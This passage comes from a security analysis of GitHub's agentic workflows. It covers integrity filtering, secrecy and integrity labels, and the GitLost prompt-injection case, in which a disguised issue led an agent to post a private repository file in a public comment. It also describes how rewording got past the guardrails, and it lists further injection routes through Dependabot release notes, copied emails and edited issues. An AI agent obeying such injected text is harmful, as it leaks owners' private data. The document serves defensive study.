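GitHub also cleans the text of an issue before passing it to the agent. Its software removes control characters, disables mentions that would notify people, and replaces links to untrusted sites. An injection written in ordinary English, with no links or control characters, would pass through unchanged, so GitHub's diagram is too generous in marking the result as safe for AI consumption.

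Finally, the firewall records the agent's network destinations, the proxy records its requests to the model, and the gateway records its tool calls. These logs help maintainers reconstruct an incident. GitHub also built them because software that can record a message at a boundary can block it there too.

### Five levels of trust

The gateway uses its position to filter what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* (GitHub Next is the company's research group) describes the method. It ranks each issue, comment, pull request and commit by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it:

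| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items from people with no such connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Items from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

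Maintainers can make exceptions for a trusted contractor, for instance, or for an issue that they have marked as safe. In GitHub's reference documentation, the exceptions apply in a fixed order, which comes to this:

```
def level(item):
    if item.author in blocked_users:
        return BLOCKED
    if item.has_any(refusal_labels):
        return NONE
    base = base_level(item)
    if item.author in trusted_users or item.has_any(approval_labels):
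        return max(base, APPROVED)
    return base
```

The labels in this code are the coloured labels people attach to GitHub issues. An optional feature lets maintainers use emoji the same way, so a thumbs-up can approve a comment and a thumbs-down can hide it.

The `min-integrity` line in the header sets the lowest integrity level of content the agent may read. At `approved`, the gateway removes a stranger's comment from the results before they reach the model. This would have stopped the attack by Choi and colleagues in which a stranger's comment contained a fake comment from a maintainer. The gateway takes the author from GitHub's record and removes the whole item, so the model does not have to work out where one comment ends and the next begins.

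If a workflow sets no level, the software applies `approved` in a public repository and no filter in a private one. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates these defaults to version 0.60.0, released on 17 March. Later that month, GitHub closed a gap that had left public repositories without this protection when a workflow signed in as a GitHub App, a type of account for software.

### Labels as sets

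Integrity filtering is one use of a more general model called decentralised information flow control (DIFC). Every item and every agent has two labels, one for integrity and one for secrecy, and each label is a set of tags. An item from a private repository has a secrecy tag naming that repository. GitHub Next gives two rules, which in symbols are:

```
Read:   secrecy(item)     ⊆  secrecy(agent)
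        integrity(item)   ⊇  integrity(agent)

Write:  secrecy(target)   ⊇  secrecy(agent)
        integrity(target) ⊆  integrity(agent)
```

The sign `⊆` means everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set, and `⊇` means the reverse. An action must pass both comparisons. For reading, `integrity(agent)` is the minimum the maintainer has chosen.

Suppose Kettle's maintainers raise the minimum to `approved`. Sets reproduce the ranking only if each level includes the tags of the levels below it, so the agent's integrity label is `{unapproved, approved}`. A merged pull request has the label `{unapproved, approved, merged}`, which contains both of the agent's tags, so the agent may read it. A stranger's comment has the empty label `{}`, so the gateway removes it.

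To keep information secret, the rules let it flow only to places at least as secret as its source. An agent that may read a private repository can write back to that repository, but not to a public page.

GitHub divides the work between a guard and a reference monitor. The guard contains the logic specific to GitHub and tags each item. The monitor then compares the sets of tags, and its logic doesn't depend on what they mean. To add another source, such as a company's chat service, developers only need to write a new guard. A small monitor is easier to inspect, but it will also enforce any tag the guard gets wrong.

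CaMeL and FIDES use similar labels. CaMeL labels each value in a program, while GitHub's rules give the agent a single pair of labels that covers everything it has read. The single pair suits an agent that works in an ordinary loop, because nobody can tell which texts in its context influenced a particular sentence it writes.

GitHub Next reported that the system did not yet enforce the secrecy half of the rules. The system labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not stop it from going where it should not. According to the page, integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories.

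### GitLost

*GitLost* (Levi, Noma Security, 6 July 2026) describes such a leak. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a public comment. It could also read the account's other repositories, including private ones.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's cautious-looking header, which lets the agent read the code, issues and pull requests of its own repository and write comments. According to GitHub's FAQ, an agent needs a separate personal access token to read other repositories, and the maintainer has to create and configure it. Noma's researchers had given the workflow such a token.

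They then opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's note after a meeting, with a short list of questions. In one they asked about a file in the public repository, and in the next they asked for the file of the same name in a private repository called `testlocal`. After someone assigned the issue, the agent fetched both files and posted their contents in a public reply. The private file contained only a title and a short description, but the agent could have posted valuable source code in the same way.

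The leak triggered none of the deterministic checks. The agent did not need to steal a key, because the gateway used the token on its behalf. The data left through GitHub, so the firewall had no suspicious destination to block. The agent posted a comment, which the header allowed. The file contained no password or forbidden link for the cleaning step to remove.

Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails failed once he reworded the request to read as a natural continuation of the list. MCP Directory takes this to mean he got past the threat-detection job. But Levi writes that the model reframed its output rather than refusing, which could describe the agent as easily as the threat-detection job. He gives no success rates for the different wordings, so his tests do not establish how much the rewording mattered.

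The workflow's integrity setting is also uncertain. Its header had no `min-integrity` line, and the compiled file took the value from a variable that the software set at run time. GitHub's documented default for a public repository is `approved`, under which the gateway should remove a stranger's issue from anything the agent fetches. It would let through one from the repository's owner, however, and the researchers were testing in their own repository.

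The filter may not have applied to the issue. The gateway checks the results of tool calls, but GitHub's design passes the text of a triggering issue to the agent through the separate cleaning step. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the agent would disclose a private file, but weaker evidence for Noma's claim that any outsider could have caused this, at least under the default settings.

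### Whose mistake it was

Several developers objected that Noma had itself caused the problem by giving an agent a token for private repositories and letting it answer public questions. GitHub's documentation tells maintainers to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights called the workflow misconfigured in its headline, *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

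The objection is fair, since a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some real companies probably use one broad token for convenience, though it gives no count.

The header is a better reason to hold GitHub partly responsible. A reviewer reading it would have seen permission to read only one repository, because the broader token was configured separately. A data flow diagram drawn from the header alone would show no private data entering the agent. The product appeals to maintainers mainly because they can declare an agent's limits in one readable file, but this file omitted the most important access, which came from the broader token.

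The combination was also well known by then. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a May 2025 attack in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a malicious issue in a public repository to make an agent disclose private information through GitHub's own tools. Willison identified it as a case of the lethal trifecta, and GitLost fits the same description.

GitHub had not changed its code in response by the time the July reports appeared. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a note in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, another news site.

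### The write rule applied to GitLost

GitHub's published rules would have refused the public comment if the software had enforced them. This is a deduction from the rules, not the result of a test. Let the agent's secrecy label be `{testlocal}`, which it needs in order to read the private repository. The public repository's secrecy label is `{}`, because anyone may read it. The four steps of the attack then give these comparisons:

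| Step | Rule for secrecy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | item ⊆ agent | `{}` ⊆ `{testlocal}` | Allowed |
| Read the public file | item ⊆ agent | `{}` ⊆ `{testlocal}` | Allowed |
| Read the private file | item ⊆ agent | `{testlocal}` ⊆ `{testlocal}` | Allowed |
| Comment on the public issue | target ⊇ agent | `{}` ⊇ `{testlocal}` | Refused |

The last comparison fails because the empty set does not contain `testlocal`. A write must pass both comparisons, so integrity makes no difference here.

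The maintainer could not avoid the refusal by choosing a different label. An agent whose secrecy label includes `testlocal` cannot comment publicly, and an agent whose label omits it cannot read the private file. No label permits both steps, so the wording of the issue is irrelevant. This protection is much stronger than the threat-detection job, which has to recognise each attack from its text.

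The protection would depend on correct labels, as CaMeL's does. The guard would have to tag the private file, and the agent's label would have to stay with the recorded comment until the separate job posted it. That job would also need the destination's true label. In the compiled file from Noma's test, the setting for writes was `accept: ["*"]`, which MCP Directory interprets as no check on a comment's content. If the write rule used this setting, it would treat the destination's secrecy label as containing every possible tag, so the comparison could never fail.

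Enforcing the rule would also block useful work. Suppose Kettle keeps its test results in a private repository and wants an agent to tell people publicly which version fixes their bug. The monitor would block the reply even if it contained only a version number, because it compares labels and doesn't examine the text. As GitHub Next describes the rules, the agent must have the private tag before it reads anything, so it couldn't comment publicly even in a run where it never opened the private repository.

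FIDES handles this case more flexibly by updating the context's label as the agent reads. Kettle's agent could comment freely until it opened the private results, after which someone with authority over those results would have to approve the reply before it was posted. GitHub already lets maintainers require a reviewer before a write job runs. A reviewer would probably have noticed a private file copied into a public comment, but a private fact reworded in a single sentence would be much harder to notice.

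GitHub already offered a simpler restriction than secrecy rules for workflows like Noma's. The `allowed-repos` setting limits the repositories an agent can read, whatever its token permits. If the workflow's header had listed only the public repository, the gateway should have refused the request for the private file. But if a maintainer leaves the setting out, it defaults to every repository the token can reach.

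### What changed after July

The October release added more isolation. Rojas reports that agents can now run in small virtual machines, which separate them from the runner more strongly than containers do. He also cites independent coverage of "enclaves", which are designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Enclaves address the right problem, but he does not explain whether they enforce the write rule or protect a workflow like Noma's.

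In late November GitHub's home page for the project listed six layers of defence: compiler checks, the sandbox, credential isolation, integrity filtering, threat detection and safe outputs. The list did not include a secrecy rule. The page named the lethal trifecta and presented the six layers as preventing agents from leaking private data, but its diagram defined private data as secrets and credentials, which excludes the text of a private repository. The sandbox can keep a password from the agent, but not a private file that the maintainer has given the agent permission to read.

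The October specification states more openly that an agent may stay within the limits its maintainers have set and still write something that looks legitimate but is inappropriate. It recommends monitoring and periodic review. GitLost's comment fits this description. Maintainers should assume that a workflow with a public trigger, a token for private repositories and permission to comment publicly can still leak private data, unless they have restricted one of the three.

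GitHub has extended its integrity rules to agents' memory. Workflows can save notes for later runs, and the specification gives each integrity level its own store. Without this separation, a run that had read strangers' comments could save a false note, and a run restricted to merged code might later rely on it. OpenClaw has this problem because it uses a single memory file. GitHub avoids it by recording the integrity level of the run that wrote each note, which ordinary code can do without judging whether the note is true.

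### What declaration costs maintainers

Choosing a level of trust is hardest for triage, one of the jobs GitHub advertises most. GitHub's categories treat people as contributors when they contribute code, so somebody who has only reported bugs usually falls under `none`. If Kettle set its minimum to `unapproved`, the gateway would hide older reports written by many of the people whose reports the agent is supposed to compare.

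That is why the example at the start uses `none`. GitHub recommends this level only when someone reviews the agent's outputs before they take effect. Kettle's maintainers could set the minimum to `approved` and mark each safe report with an approval label, but they would then have to read every report before the agent did, which is much of the work they wanted to automate. Integrity filtering is more useful for agents that change code, because they can work mainly from merged material.

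Filtering can also cause mistakes that are hard to see, because the model receives a shorter list with no sign that anything was removed. If the gateway removes the original report of a bug, Kettle's agent may tell a user that nobody has reported the problem before. The gateway logs each removed item with its author and the reason for removal, and GitHub Next advises starting at `approved` and adjusting the level after reading those logs. A company with a hundred workflows would need somebody to do that regularly.

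The exceptions add to this work. Maintainers can block or trust users in the header, but an organisation can also add names through central variables that apply to every workflow. A security team can therefore block an account everywhere at once, but the header no longer shows the whole policy.

Another gap is in the steps that run before the agent starts, such as a script that gathers recent comments. A proxy filters what these scripts fetch from GitHub, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of repositories. The lists of blocked and trusted users take effect only later. A script could therefore fetch a comment from a blocked contributor whose ordinary level was high enough and save it in a file for the agent, where the model might read it.

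Maintainers can also add their own jobs, or turn off strict mode and give the agent's job write permission. The product's protections cover neither case, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). An agent that can write directly can bypass safe outputs and their limit of one comment.

Writing the header is still less work than writing a CaMeL policy for every tool. Most of the header consists of choices a maintainer has to make anyway, such as when the agent should run and what it should produce. The compiler catches malformed settings but not valid ones that are unwise.

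### What an author's name cannot show

GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments then count as `approved`. An honest maintainer can cause the same problem by copying a customer's email into a new issue. GitHub records her as the author, so an injection in the email gets her level of trust.

Private repositories are especially exposed to this, because GitHub treats everything in them as `approved`. If a company's support form turns customer messages into issues in a private repository, anyone can write text that the agent reads, even though only employees can open the repository. Copilot's mailbox had the same weakness.

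A stranger's pull request gets the highest level once a maintainer merges it, but the maintainer, who probably examined the code carefully, may have skimmed the description. Approval labels raise a similar problem because they apply to an issue, not to a particular version of its text. The author could edit an approved issue, and under GitHub's published order the label would still raise it to `approved`. Tying each approval to a hash of the text, as some developers propose for skills, would prevent this.

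Filtering by author also covers only GitHub. An agent may read a web page on an approved domain or the documentation of an installed package, and neither has an author whom GitHub can rank. GitHub plans guards for other sources, such as Slack and the issue tracker Jira. These would need their own rules for whom to trust, since a company's chat may include guests and its tracker may accept messages from customers.

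Even GitHub's trusted bots can pass on text written by strangers. Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes updates to the packages a project uses, is on the built-in list, so its pull requests count as `approved`. They often quote the new version's release notes, which the package's developers wrote. An attacker who controlled a small package could put an injection in those notes and wait for Dependabot to copy them into a pull request. To catch that, the guard would have to label the quoted notes separately from the rest of the pull request.
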